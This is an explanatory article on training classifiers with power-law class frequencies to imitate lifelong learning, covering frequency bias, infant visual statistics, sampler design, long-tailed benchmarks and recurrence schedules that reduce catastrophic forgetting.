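# Training classifiers on power-law class frequencies to imitate lifelong learning, and the bias toward frequent classes that results

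## What power-law class frequencies are and why they stand in for lifelong learning

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a list. Engineers train it by giving it examples that people have labelled and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Experimenters usually give every class the same number of examples. Some researchers instead let the class frequencies follow a power law, so that a few classes supply most of the examples and the rest appear rarely. They do this to imitate lifelong learning, since people and animals encounter the things around them in roughly these proportions. A classifier trained this way tends to assign rare or new inputs to frequent classes.

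### Training a classifier

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a small example with three classes (cat, chicken and dog) and inputs of four numbers each. For each class, the model multiplies the four numbers by four weights, sums the products and adds another number called the bias term, which is unrelated to bias in the sense of prejudice. The model therefore has 12 weights and 3 bias terms. The three totals are the logits, or raw scores, of the classes. Logits can be negative and need not sum to one, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If an image produces logits of 2 for cat, 1 for chicken and 0 for dog, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Large neural networks do far more computation between the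 input and the logits, but most classifiers end with this same step.

Now suppose the image shows a dog. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class, here 2.41. If the image had shown a cat, the loss would have been 0.41. Training makes small changes to the weights and bias terms to reduce the average loss. The direction of these changes depends on the slope of the loss with respect to each class's logit, which is the model's probability for that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. Here the slopes are 0.67, 0.24 and −0.91, so a training step raises the dog logit and lowers the other two.

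The same subtraction explains why class frequencies matter. Each dog image pushes the dog logit up, and each image of another class pushes it down. If a model ignores its input and has only three bias terms, and is trained on 90 cats, 9 chickens and 1 dog, the pushes cancel when its probabilities reach 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. These match each class's share of the training data, which is called the class prior because it doesn't depend on the input. A working classifier also uses the input, but the prior can still determine the answer when the input is blurred or unlike anything in training.

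Frequency bias is a model's tendency to give rare or new inputs the labels of frequent classes. If 90 percent of photographs show cats, both in training and in later use, then "cat" is a sensible guess for a blurred one. But the bias does harm when the rare classes are the ones that matter, or when an input belongs to a class that was absent from the training data. The bias also extends beyond the model's bias terms. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (2025) attributes poor results on rare classes both to frequent classes dominating how the boundaries between classes are set and to the network extracting poor features from skewed data.

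### Power laws, heads and tails

Early in the twentieth century the physicist Felix Auerbach ranked German cities by population and noticed that the city of rank r had about 1/r of the population of the largest. Dresden, then sixth, should have had a sixth of Berlin's population, and the true ratio was 1 to 6.22, as Altmann (2024) recounts in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*. Auerbach's rule is a special case of a power law, also known as a Zipfian distribution. For a sampler that draws classes, with c as the rank of a class, the general form is

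p(c) = 1 / (Z · c^α)

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponent α sets how steeply frequency falls with rank. At α = 0 all classes are equally frequent. With cat, chicken and dog at ranks 1, 2 and 3, an exponent of 1 gives them 55, 27 and 18 percent of the examples, and an exponent of 2 gives them 73, 18 and 8 percent.

The skew depends on the exponent, but Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning* that it also increases with the number of items. At α = 1.5, the most frequent of three classes is about five times as common as the rarest. With 1,000 classes, it is roughly 31,600 times as common, and the rarest class appears on average once in about 80,600 draws.

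The literature reports power-law exponents under two conventions. Word frequency falls with rank at an exponent α close to 1, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Linguists also count how many words share a given frequency, which yields another power law with exponent β = 1 + 1/α, so the same text has an α near 1 and a β near 2. Using β = 2 as the exponent in the formula above gives a far steeper distribution than the one observed. Zipf's law is only approximate. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) fitted three versions of it to 31,075 English texts in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, and the best version gave an acceptable fit for about 40 percent of them. An artificial sampler follows the formula exactly, so its class frequencies are more regular than those in the real world.

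The few most frequent classes are called head classes, and the many rare ones are called tail classes. No natural boundary separates them, so each experimenter chooses one. Chan and colleagues, for instance, treat the rarest 20 percent of situations as rare. "Long-tailed" is a looser and more common term for any data with a few very frequent classes and many rare ones, whether or not a power law fits. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for imbalanced data with a very large number of tail classes that together carry a lot of weight, but acknowledges that many people now use "long-tailed" and "imbalanced" interchangeably.

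The term covers two separate properties. *SELECT* (2024), a benchmark of methods for assembling image datasets, measures both the share of examples that belong to the most common classes and the share of classes with fewer than some number of examples, such as 100. A power law can make both shares large. In 1.2 million draws over 1,000 classes at α = 1.5, the 50 most frequent classes would have about 91 percent of the examples, and about 720 classes would have fewer than 100 each.

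### Ordinary benchmarks and lifelong learning

By contrast, Fashion-MNIST, a standard dataset of small clothing pictures, has ten classes, each with 6,000 training images and 1,000 test images. In the usual arrangement, the software shuffles the training images and the model typically goes through all of them several times. Each full pass is called an epoch. This arrangement relies on the assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution.

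A child's experience has little of this. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (Smith and Slone, 2017) describes that experience as extremely skewed and ordered in time. Lifelong learning, or continual learning, is the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from a stream of data. New classes can appear at any moment, and the model has to retain the old ones. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines it as incremental learning from a non-stationary stream, meaning one whose distribution changes over time.

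Neural networks are bad at lifelong learning. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) give the standard example in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*. A network is trained to recognise handwritten 0s and 1s, then trained on only 2s and 3s, and so on up to 8s and 9s. Without countermeasures, accuracy on the earlier digits falls almost to zero, because the network labels every image as one of the two latest digits. Losing old classes while training on new ones is called catastrophic forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues explain that the same network can learn both sets of examples if the training mixes them, so lack of capacity is not the cause.

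Forgetting can look much like frequency bias, since in both cases the model gives one group of inputs the labels of another. But the model favours recent labels after sequential training and frequent labels after skewed training. When a training stream is both skewed and ordered, both effects may contribute to a wrong answer, and an experimenter can't tell them apart from overall accuracy alone.

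### Three meanings of imitating lifelong learning

Gandhi and Lake (2019) introduced power-law sampling to this literature in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*. They drew classes with weights of 1/c^1.5 "to simulate a naturalistic lifelong learning scenario", then picked a random image from each drawn class. They tested whether classifiers are biased toward assigning unfamiliar images to new classes, and found a bias toward familiar and frequent classes instead.

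"Lifelong" can refer to at least three properties of training data: unequal class frequencies, a single pass through a stream, and classes that appear and recur over time. An experiment can have any of these without the others, and a power law provides only the unequal frequencies.

A power law describes how often each class appears, but a model learns from examples in a particular order. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, where they use "stream" only for examples in the order they arrive. In their experiments, a small network learned to copy another network whose behaviour changed gradually. When they reversed the order of the stretches of material, the pattern of what the network retained also reversed, and when they shuffled the stretches, retention no longer depended on position in the original stream.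 Class frequencies cannot explain these differences, because reordering the examples leaves the frequencies unchanged.

In a single pass, the model receives each example only once. Van de Ven and colleagues note that "online" usually has this sense and that "streaming" usually means one example at a time, though usage varies. *MIST* (2026), a paper on decision trees for streams, names the single exposure as one reason forgetting is worse in streams than in ordinary batch training. A power-law sampler does not impose this restriction. If it draws with replacement from a finite dataset, it repeats examples from the head classes many times. Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters that Gandhi and Lake used, has 1,623 classes with 20 images each. At α = 1.5, the most frequent character takes about 39 percent of the draws, so each of its images comes up about 20 times in the first 1,000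 draws.

Appearance and recurrence are matters of schedule. Van de Ven and colleagues describe the stream as a series of draws in which each part of the material has some probability of supplying the next example, and they define the schedule as how these probabilities change over time. Under plain power-law sampling, training counts as ordinary learning from an unbalanced distribution rather than continual learning by their definition, because the probabilities never change.

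Under power-law sampling, rare classes take a long time to turn up by chance, so new classes keep arriving for much of the run, and Gandhi and Lake relied on that. But a class that arrives late is nearly always rare, whereas in life something new, such as a colleague or a telephone, can be frequent from the first day. Power-law sampling therefore ties novelty to rarity, which makes it hard to separate a model's trouble with new classes from its trouble with rare ones.

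Continual-learning benchmarks often use a class-incremental design, in which each class appears in only one stage of training. Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* that this exaggerates forgetting, because in many real settings old things come back without anyone arranging it. This recurrence refreshes what the learner knows about old classes. Rehearsal, also called replay, does too, but it requires the learner to store old examples and choose to train on them again.

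The schedule on which classes appear can determine which method performs best. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024) compared the finalists of a competition with a plain replay method that kept 2,000 examples. Every finalist beat replay on streams where classes repeated, but all of them did worse than replay on a stream without repetition. A conclusion about lifelong learning drawn from one kind of stream may therefore not hold for another.

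Experimenters who train on power-law frequencies have to make several choices, including the exponent, the number of classes, which class gets which rank, and whether the order of examples carries any structure. The choice of test set also matters. A natural test set keeps the skewed frequencies of the training data, while a balanced one has equally many examples of every class, and the two can give opposite impressions. Chan and colleagues trained a simulated agent to respond to 50 objects with power-law frequencies. It scored almost perfectly when the test objects followed the training frequencies, but it responded correctly to the ten rarest objects less than 60 percent of the time.

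Neither kind of test set covers entirely new classes. For those, Gandhi and Lake use the mutual exclusivity score, which is the total probability a model gives to unseen classes when shown an input from one of them. The score is named after children's habit of assuming that an object with one name does not need a second. Logit adjustment, a widely used remedy for the bias toward frequent classes, corrects each class's score by the logarithm of its training frequency. With 90 cats and 1 dog in the training data, it raises the dog's score by 4.5 relative to the cat's. The right amount depends on how often dogs will appear after training, which can't be determined from the training frequencies.

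## Choosing the class frequencies and building the sampler

Gandhi and Lake cited Smith and Slone for the claim that people meet some categories far more often than others. Smith and Slone relied on recordings from head cameras that infants wore at home. These recordings and later ones show strongly skewed category frequencies. They give weaker support for an exact power law, and the exponents they support are lower than Gandhi and Lake's 1.5.

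### What head cameras record

Clerkin, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *Real-world visual statistics and infants' first-learned object names*, collected video from eight infants aged eight and a half to ten and a half months. They picked out 147 mealtimes, counting cooking and clearing up as part of a meal. The mealtimes totaled 8.5 hours of video, from which they took one image every five seconds, 5,775 in all. They paid four coders per image to name up to five objects in it. The coders named 745 kinds of object. Seven kinds, less than 1 percent of the 745, each appeared in more than 1,000 images and together made up 33 percent of all the objects reported. More than three quarters of the kinds appeared in 25 images or fewer.

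Clerkin and colleagues also fitted a power law, with a count-based exponent β of 2.44, which corresponds to an α of 1/(2.44 − 1), or about 0.69. The fit leaves out more than three quarters of the kinds of object, those with fewer than 238 appearances, and these rare objects matter most to anyone studying rare classes. For the remaining kinds, a statistical test showed no significant departure from a power law.

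A cruder check uses the whole list of 745 classes. If their frequencies followed an exact power law, the seven most frequent classes would make up 15 percent of the total at an exponent of 0.69, 36 percent at 1, and 74 percent at 1.5. They make up 33 percent, which corresponds to an exponent slightly below 1.

Smith and Slone use these data in an argument about machine learning. They call the distributions of objects and faces "power-law-like", and report that the three people an infant sees most account for about 80 percent of the faces in view during the first year. Yet two-year-olds can learn a category from one example. A child who sees one green tractor and hears its name will then recognise tractors of other colours and makes. Smith and Slone propose that long experience with a few objects teaches infants how an object's appearance changes with viewing conditions, and that this knowledge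 carries over to rare objects. In support, they cite experiments in which newborn chicks that had seen only one object, moving slowly and smoothly, could recognise it from unfamiliar angles.

Their proposal depends on both continuous viewing and skewed class frequencies. A sampler that draws unrelated photographs reproduces only the skew, so the proposal could still be right even if a network trained that way handles rare classes badly.

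Clerkin and Smith (2022), in *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, repeated the exercise with 14 infants, 87 mealtimes and 11,549 images, this time also recording speech. They analysed 40 categories that infants saw or heard named especially often. The frequencies of these objects in view had a skewness of 1.76, where a symmetrical distribution has a skewness of 0. They report no power-law fit in the main text, and choosing 40 common categories removed most of the tail that a fit would need.

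The head-camera counts describe only how often a child sees each object, and the speech recordings show that children hear the names much less often. On average, each of the 40 objects was in view at 45 percent of mealtimes, but someone said its name at only 7 percent. Clerkin and Smith found no significant correlation between how often infants saw an object and how often they heard its name. Ordinary classifier training pairs every image with its label, so the experimenter has to use one set of frequencies for both seeing and naming.

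Mealtimes might also be unusual. In *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view*, Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2026) analysed 868 hours of home video from 31 children aged 5 to 36 months, using software to find objects in more than 3 million frames. A few categories, such as cups and chairs, dominated, while most others appeared rarely. The recordings come from the BabyView collection, whose families live mostly in the United States, according to *The BabyView dataset* (2024).

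Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2025) describe the counting in an earlier report on the same recordings, *Quantifying infants' everyday experiences with objects*. They took one frame per second and used software to detect things named by 288 words that children learn early. The software detected 139 categories. In a check against 100 frames that two of the researchers labelled by hand, about 71 percent of the detections were correct, and the software found about 81 percent of the objects. The category frequencies are strongly skewed, but the report doesn't fit a power law to them. The word list leaves out objects that young children don't usually name, so the true tail is longer than the measured one.

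Studies that pool many children don't show whether any single child's experience is skewed in this way. Kaplan and Yu tested this in *Near-Zipfian Distribution is Prevalent in Infant Input*. Their 35 participants, aged 14 to 31 months, wore eye trackers while playing with their parents and 27 toys. For each toy, the researchers measured the share of its time in view that the child spent looking at it. They fitted these shares with 1/(r + b)^α, a power law with an added constant b that flattens the curve at the top ranks. The fitted curves for individual children correlated with the data at 0.98 on average.

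A high correlation is easy to get here because the analysis covered only 23 toys, the formula has two adjustable numbers, and both the curve and the ranked data can only fall. An exponential curve might have fit nearly as well. Kaplan and Yu don't report the exponents in their text. Their result does show that the skew appears in individual children, and that infants produce some of it themselves by choosing what to look at.

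Other kinds of data suggest similar exponents. *Statistics of high-level scene context* found that the frequency of objects in a database of labelled scenes was inversely proportional to rank, which means an α of about 1. Clerkin and colleagues caution that such photographs may not match what infants see, because adults choose and frame them. For words in spoken English, *On the physical origin of linguistic laws and lognormality in speech* gives a typical range of 0.6 to 1.5.

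Gandhi and Lake state their exponent of 1.5 without deriving it from measurements. It is a reasonable choice for testing a classifier under severe skew. An experiment meant to resemble infants' experience should also include an exponent between 0.7 and 1.

### The sampler step by step

Suppose the experimenter wants to train on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with an exponent of 1.5.

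1. Shuffle the list of classes and number them from 1 to 1,000. This number is the rank, c.
2. Give each class a weight of 1/c^1.5. The first three weights are 1, 0.354 and 0.192, and the last is 0.0000316.
3. Add up the weights, which gives 2.549, and divide each weight by this total. The first three probabilities are 0.392, 0.139 and 0.075.
4. Pick a random number between 0 and 1 and go down the ranks, adding up the probabilities until the running total exceeds it. The running totals begin 0.392, 0.531 and 0.606, so a random number of 0.57 selects the third class.
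5. Pick one image from that class, giving each image the same chance.

Gandhi and Lake describe c as the index of the class and do not mention shuffling. The order of a dataset's classes is often meaningful. ImageNet's usual order begins with several kinds of fish, and Omniglot groups its characters by alphabet. Without shuffling, the head might consist of fish, and the experimenter could not tell whether a result was due to the frequency of those classes or to their content. Repeating the experiment with several shuffles also puts the same class in the head in some runs and in the tail in others, which helps distinguish rare classes from difficult ones.

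With these settings, the most frequent class takes about 39 percent of the draws and the top ten take about 78 percent. The rarest 500 classes share about 1 percent. The rarest class appears once in 80,600 draws on average, but there is a 37 percent chance that it won't appear at all in that many draws.

The skew is also visible within a single training batch. Gandhi and Lake used batches of 256 images for ImageNet. About 100 of those images would belong to the most frequent class, and the batch would contain about 51 classes, compared with about 226 if all classes were equally frequent.

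### The chance that the next class is new

An experimenter who wants new classes to keep arriving needs to know how quickly the supply runs out. Suppose the sampler has made t draws. A single draw misses class c with probability 1 − p(c), and the draws are independent, so all t of them miss it with probability (1 − p(c))^t. The next draw produces class c with probability p(c). Multiplying the two gives the chance that the next draw is class c and that c is new. Adding these products over all the classes gives the chance that the next draw belongs to any new class:

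U(t) = Σ p(c) · (1 − p(c))^t

With cat, chicken and dog at an exponent of 1, the probabilities are 0.545, 0.273 and 0.182. The chance that the fourth draw is the first to show a given animal is 0.051 for cat, 0.105 for chicken and 0.100 for dog, which adds up to about a 26 percent chance of a new animal. Cat contributes least, although it is the most common, because the first three draws have very probably included one already.

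*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives this sum as the error rate of the simplest possible learner, which memorises every item it meets and fails on everything else. It shows that how the sum declines depends on the class frequencies. The chance of a new class falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−t/m), when there are m equally frequent classes. With infinitely many classes and a power law whose exponent α is above 1, it falls as t^(−(α−1)/α). At α = 1.5 this is t^(−1/3), so halving the chance takes eight times as many draws. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) obtains the same law and notes that researchers studying assembly and repair work had found it independently. Both papers write the rank exponent as 1 plus a parameter, so α = 1.5 appears in their formulas as 0.5.

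The decline is slow because there are many classes, each with a negligible probability. After t draws, the sampler has probably produced most classes with a probability well above 1/t and missed most of those well below it. With 1,000 classes, α = 1.5 and 10,000 draws, class probability drops to 1/t at about rank 249. The classes beyond that rank hold 2.5 percent of the total probability, close to the exact value of U(t), 2.0 percent.

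| Draws so far | Chance of a new class, α = 1.5 | Chance of a new class, equal frequencies | Classes met, α = 1.5 | Classes met, equal frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 99% | 6 | 10 |
| 100 | 18% | 90% | 28 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 37% | 118 | 632 |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 0.005% | 422 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.14% | practically 0 | 922 | 1,000 |

These figures are for 1,000 classes. Early in training, the power-law stream supplies far fewer new classes than the uniform one. After about 3,200 draws, the chance that the next draw is a new class is 4 percent for both streams, and from then on only the power-law stream supplies a noticeable number of new classes. Because the list of classes is finite, that stream's chance falls faster than t^(−1/3), and new classes all but stop once the number of draws is well past 80,600.

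Gandhi and Lake plot the probability that an image belongs to a new class, but they calculate it differently from U(t), as the share of unused training images that belong to unseen classes. This ignores how rarely the sampler would draw those images. Their measure for ImageNet falls below 5 percent after 111,872 images, whereas U(t) with the same exponent and number of classes does so after about 2,100. U(t) is the better measure of how often a learner in the stream would meet a new class.

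### Exponent, number of classes and training budget

The exponent has the largest effect. For 1,000 classes:

| Exponent | Share of top class | Share of top ten | Rarest class appears once in | Classes met in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 1,000 draws | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 4.2% | 17% | 2,980 draws | 991 |
| 1 | 13% | 39% | 7,490 draws | 908 |
| 1.5 | 39% | 78% | 80,600 draws | 422 |
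| 2 | 61% | 94% | 1.64 million draws | 132 |

With the exponents that the infant data support, the sampler draws nearly every class at least once within 10,000 draws, so the experiment mostly tests how a model treats rare classes. With an exponent of 1.5 or 2, many classes still haven't appeared by then, so the experiment also tests how the model treats new classes.

Two experiments with the same exponent can differ a good deal in skew if they use different numbers of classes, and the effect depends on the exponent. At 1.5, going from 100 classes to Omniglot's 1,623 lowers the top class's share only from 41 to 39 percent, because the added classes receive very little of the total probability. But the rarest class goes from one draw in 2,400 to one in about 168,000. At an exponent of 1, the added classes receive a larger share of the draws, and going from 100 to 10,000 classes cuts the top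 class's share from 19 to 10 percent.

Whether skewed or equal class frequencies work better in training can depend on the training budget, meaning the total number of draws. Novikov considers a learner that masters a situation the first time it comes up and then meets four situations that occur 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of the time. After two training examples drawn at those same frequencies, the learner has a 57.5 percent chance of knowing the next situation it meets, compared with 43.8 percent if the training frequencies are equal. After 20 examples, equal frequencies do better, with 99.7 percent compared with 97.6 percent for the skewed ones.

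Novikov also works out the best training frequencies for this learner. With two examples, it should train only on the two most frequent situations. As the number of examples grows, the best training frequencies approach equality, however often each situation occurs in use. If the learner can forget, leaving out rare situations is no longer optimal, because it then has to meet them regularly.

The same reversal occurs with 1,000 classes at α = 1.5. Under equal training frequencies, every class is equally likely to have been missed, so the learner's chance of meeting an unfamiliar class later does not depend on how skewed the later frequencies are. The crossing at about 3,200 draws is therefore also the point after which equal training leaves the learner less likely than skewed training does to meet an unfamiliar class when later frequencies are skewed. Novikov's model leaves out a real network's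 ability to recognise things that resemble what it has seen, so the exact crossing point is not a prediction for networks. But a comparison at a single budget may show only one side of a reversal, so reporting several budgets is safer.

### Repeated images and few images

Class frequencies determine how often the sampler draws from a class, but not how many different images it draws. In 1.2 million draws from ImageNet at α = 1.5, the sampler draws from the most frequent class about 471,000 times. That class has roughly 1,200 images, so the sampler draws each one about 390 times. It draws from the rarest class about 15 times, nearly always getting a new image.

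These numbers assume sampling with replacement, so an image can be drawn more than once. Without replacement, the top class would run out after about 3,100 draws, and the sampler could no longer follow the power law. A subset of ImageNet with exactly these frequencies and no repeats would therefore contain about 3,100 images, and classes beyond about rank 113 would each get less than one. A steep exponent makes it unavoidable to repeat images from the most frequent classes, so a sensible compromise is to shuffle each class's images and use all of them before repeating any.

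Repeating an image doesn't have the same effect as adding a new one. Suppose two classes each come up 1,000 times in training, one with 1,000 different images and the other with five images that appear 200 times each. Both classes have the same prior, but the network can reduce its loss on the five repeated images by learning their backgrounds or other accidental details. It will probably recognise new members of the first class much better.

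Omniglot has only 20 images per character, so in Gandhi and Lake's experiments the most frequent character had no more variety than one that appeared a few dozen times. The power law mostly changed how often images were repeated. In their ImageNet experiments, frequent classes also had many more distinct images than rare ones. Because the same exponent skewed the two datasets differently, a difference in results need not come from the subject matter of the images.

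Infants' experience is closer to the Omniglot case. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) reports that the three most frequent objects in a category made up 92 percent of its appearances within a mealtime. The fifth step of the sampler does not reproduce this skew, because it gives every image in a class the same chance of being drawn.

### A matched uniform control

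To attribute a result to skew, the experimenter needs a second run with an exponent of 0 and everything else unchanged, including the classes, the network, the batch size and the number of draws. Otherwise, rare classes might score low only because the network is too small or the images are too difficult.

Even in this comparison, the runs differ in how many different images they use. Over 10,000 draws from ImageNet, the uniform run uses about 9,960 different images, while a run at α = 1.5 uses about 6,200 because images from its most frequent classes repeat. If the power-law run does worse, this smaller variety could be part of the reason. A third run can test this with equal class frequencies but only about six images per class, which brings its number of different images close to that of the power-law run.

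The uniform run also needs the same class ranks as the power-law run, although they don't affect its training. The experimenter can then compare accuracy on, for example, the 200 rarest classes in the power-law run with accuracy on the same classes in the uniform run. Comparing frequent and rare classes within the power-law run alone would not separate the effect of frequency from differences in how hard the classes are to learn.

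### How standard long-tailed datasets differ from a power law

Most research on long-tailed data uses fixed datasets instead of a sampler. CIFAR-100-LT, for example, is a subset of CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs with 500 training images in each of 100 classes. In a widely used version, the largest class has all 500 images and the smallest has five. Class size decays exponentially between them, with each class about 4.5 percent smaller than the one before it.

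Like CIFAR-100-LT, a power law with an exponent of 1 would go from 500 images to 5 over 100 classes, but its class sizes would fall faster at first. Its tenth class would have 50 images and its fiftieth would have 10, compared with about 329 and 51 in CIFAR-100-LT. Papers often describe a dataset by its imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. This ratio is 100 for both distributions, so it does not identify their shape.

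ImageNet-LT is a reduced version of ImageNet. Its makers used a Pareto distribution, a type of power law, to help choose the class sizes, but the sizes do not fall with rank as a simple power law would. The 2018 version of iNaturalist contains photographs of plants, animals and fungi uploaded by members of the public, and its imbalance arose from what people happened to photograph. A simple way to compare all three datasets with the two shapes is to calculate how many images each shape would give in total if it ran from the dataset's largest class to its smallest.

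| Dataset | Classes | Largest and smallest class | Training images | Images under a power law | Images under exponential decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 500 and 5 | 10,847 | 2,600 | 10,900 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 1,280 and 5 | 115,846 | 19,600 | 230,000 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 1,000 and 2 | 437,513 | 49,900 | 1.31 million |

ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist fall between a power law and exponential decay, and both have many more middle-sized classes than a power law with the same end points. An experimenter can check a dataset's shape by plotting class size against rank. A power law forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and exponential decay forms one when only the size axis is.

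Hutter calls exponential frequencies more skewed than any power law because he is considering infinitely many classes. Exponential frequencies eventually drop below those of every power law, so the far tail has very little total probability, and the chance of a new class falls roughly as 1/t. CIFAR-100-LT has only 100 classes, far too few for this to happen, so his claim does not contradict the comparison with it.

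All three datasets are far less concentrated than Gandhi and Lake's sampler. The largest class has 4.6 percent of the images in CIFAR-100-LT, 1.1 percent in ImageNet-LT and 0.2 percent in iNaturalist, compared with 39 percent of the sampler's draws at α = 1.5. A remedy that works on these benchmarks may not work when one class is that frequent.

The datasets also have no classes that first appear late in training. Training usually goes through all the images in every epoch, so all 100 classes of CIFAR-100-LT appear in the first epoch. If training lasts 200 epochs, each of the five images in the smallest class appears 200 times. With the power-law sampler, a class that rare might not appear until late in the run, and would then probably appear with a different image each time.

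## Deciding when classes appear and return

Suppose an experimenter has six photographs of cats, three of chickens and two of dogs, so the class frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of 1. These photographs can form very different streams, depending on when each class appears. Most of the streams below consist of phases (also called tasks or experiences), which are stretches of training that each have their own set of examples.

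| Stream | Example | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | All 11 photographs in random order | An unchanging world, met at random moments |
| Phases without repetition | Two cats, then two chickens, then two dogs | A learner that loses its old material, for instance because of privacy rules |
| Phases with recurrence | Four cats; then two chickens and a cat; then two dogs, a chicken and a cat | Daily life, where familiar things keep turning up among new ones |
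| Ordered long-tailed phases | Six cats, then three chickens, then two dogs | A collection that starts with whatever is easiest to find |
| Shuffled long-tailed phases | Three chickens, then six cats, then two dogs | New things that arrive in no order of frequency |

Gandhi and Lake drew images independently, so the class of one image did not depend on the class of the one before. A child, by contrast, may see a cup throughout a meal and then not again until the evening. *Human-like Learning in Temporally Structured Environments* criticizes machine learning for relying mostly on independent draws or on simple kinds of change, such as a sequence of separate tasks. Phases that never repeat are unrealistic in the opposite way, because the cup would appear at one meal and never again. If classes do recur, the experimenter also has to choose how quickly old ones become less frequent.

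### How quickly old things stop coming back

Research on human memory offers one answer. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, Anderson and Schooler (1991) estimated how likely a person is to need a given memory at a given moment, which they call its need probability. They used three records: words in the *New York Times*, words that people said to children, and the senders of the email Anderson received between March 1985 and December 1989. They counted each appearance as a demand on memory, since a reader who sees a name in the newspaper has to recall whose it is. The probability that an item would appear fell as a power of the time since it last appeared. Anderson and Schooler argue that forgetting follows a similar curve because memory has adapted to keep available what a person is likely to need.

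Anderson and Schooler's main example of forgetting comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who measured in the 1880s how much effort people save when they relearn a list of nonsense syllables after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. Anderson and Schooler fit the savings, in percent, with 47.56 · T^(−0.126), where T is the delay in hours. The formula gives about 55 percent after 20 minutes and 21 percent after 31 days. Each doubling of the delay reduces the remaining savings by about 8 percent, so old memories fade more and more slowly. An exponential curve, which would lose the same fraction every hour, fits these data badly. Anderson and Schooler claim only that power laws are very good approximations, though.

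Heathcote and colleagues argued in 2000 that an exponential describes individual learners better than a power law does, as Gandhi, Shah and colleagues recount in *Natural Mitigation of Catastrophic Interference* (2024). Heathcote and colleagues were studying how people improve with practice, not how often events return, but their objection to averaging applies to both. Suppose one learner's errors halve every day and another's halve every ten days. The average of the two falls by 28 percent on the first day but only 7 percent on the eleventh, so it slows down like a power law even though both learners follow exponentials.

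Pooling causes another problem for anyone who wants to copy natural recurrence. In independent draws from 1,000 classes at α = 1.5, a class that last came up 10 draws ago has, on average, a 3.4 percent chance of coming up next. The chance is 0.38 percent after an absence of 100 draws and 0.045 percent after 1,000. This decline is close to a power law of recency with an exponent of 1, but it occurs only because the classes that have been absent longer are mostly rare ones, and each class's own chance stays constant throughout.

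A recency curve pooled over many items is therefore weak evidence that a stream has any structure in time. The experimenter can check by shuffling the record and replotting the curve. Any decline that remains comes from unequal frequencies alone. Words in a newspaper cluster because a story runs for days, so part of the decline that Anderson and Schooler found would presumably disappear after shuffling.

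*Learning in Temporally Structured Environments* models the time structure of streams directly as 1/f noise, a fluctuating signal whose correlation with its own past falls as a power law. It uses a network in which each weight is the sum of several parts that learn and decay at different speeds, so some parts can follow the latest change while others retain older material. Instead of 1/f noise, most experiments on recurrence use phases, which are easier to build and compare.

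### Power-law recurrence as a training stream

Lyndgaard and colleagues (2022) tried power-law recurrence on a small network that learned the logical functions AND, OR, XOR and NAND in sequence. The share of examples from an earlier function fell as a power of the number of functions in between. According to Gandhi and colleagues, the results suggested that power-law recurrence reduces forgetting, but the experiment didn't compare it with other remedies or with training on all the functions at once.

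Gandhi and colleagues (the first author is Atith Gandhi, not the Gandhi of Gandhi and Lake) made those comparisons with images. They used three standard collections, each divided into phases that introduce new classes: SplitMNIST, with ten handwritten digits; SplitCIFAR-100, with the photographs of CIFAR-100; and SplitTinyImageNet, with 200 classes of somewhat larger photographs. The number of images from a group of classes follows the rule

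f(x) = a · x^(−b)

where x is the age of the group in phases, counting its first phase as 1, and a is the number of images in that first phase. In the main experiments with ten phases, b is 1. Ten new CIFAR-100 classes then bring 5,000 images in their first phase, 2,500 in the next, about 1,667 in the one after that, and 500 in the tenth. The images that return are a random selection from those of the previous phase. An old class therefore never brings a new photograph, and its variety shrinks as it ages.

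Gandhi and colleagues mainly compared recurrence with experience replay, which used a fixed number of stored images from every old class. They matched the total number of old images that the two methods used by the end of the run. They also tested an exponential version of recurrence with the same total. They ran every experiment with five random seeds and used balanced test sets. Joint training, which uses all classes at once, served as the upper limit.

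| Accuracy after the last phase | Power-law recurrence | Experience replay | Exponential recurrence | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitMNIST, 5 phases | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.948 | 0.978 |
| SplitCIFAR-100, 10 phases | 0.429 | 0.399 | 0.373 | 0.505 |
| SplitCIFAR-100, 20 phases | 0.432 | 0.386 | 0.359 | 0.505 |
| SplitTinyImageNet, 10 phases | 0.250 | 0.242 | 0.222 | 0.341 |
| SplitTinyImageNet, 20 phases | 0.270 | 0.207 | 0.183 | 0.341 |

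Power-law recurrence did best on the two harder datasets, and its lead over replay grew when the same classes arrived in 20 phases instead of 10. Replay did slightly better on SplitMNIST. With 10 phases on SplitTinyImageNet, power-law recurrence led by 0.008, less than the spread between seeds across its runs (0.009).

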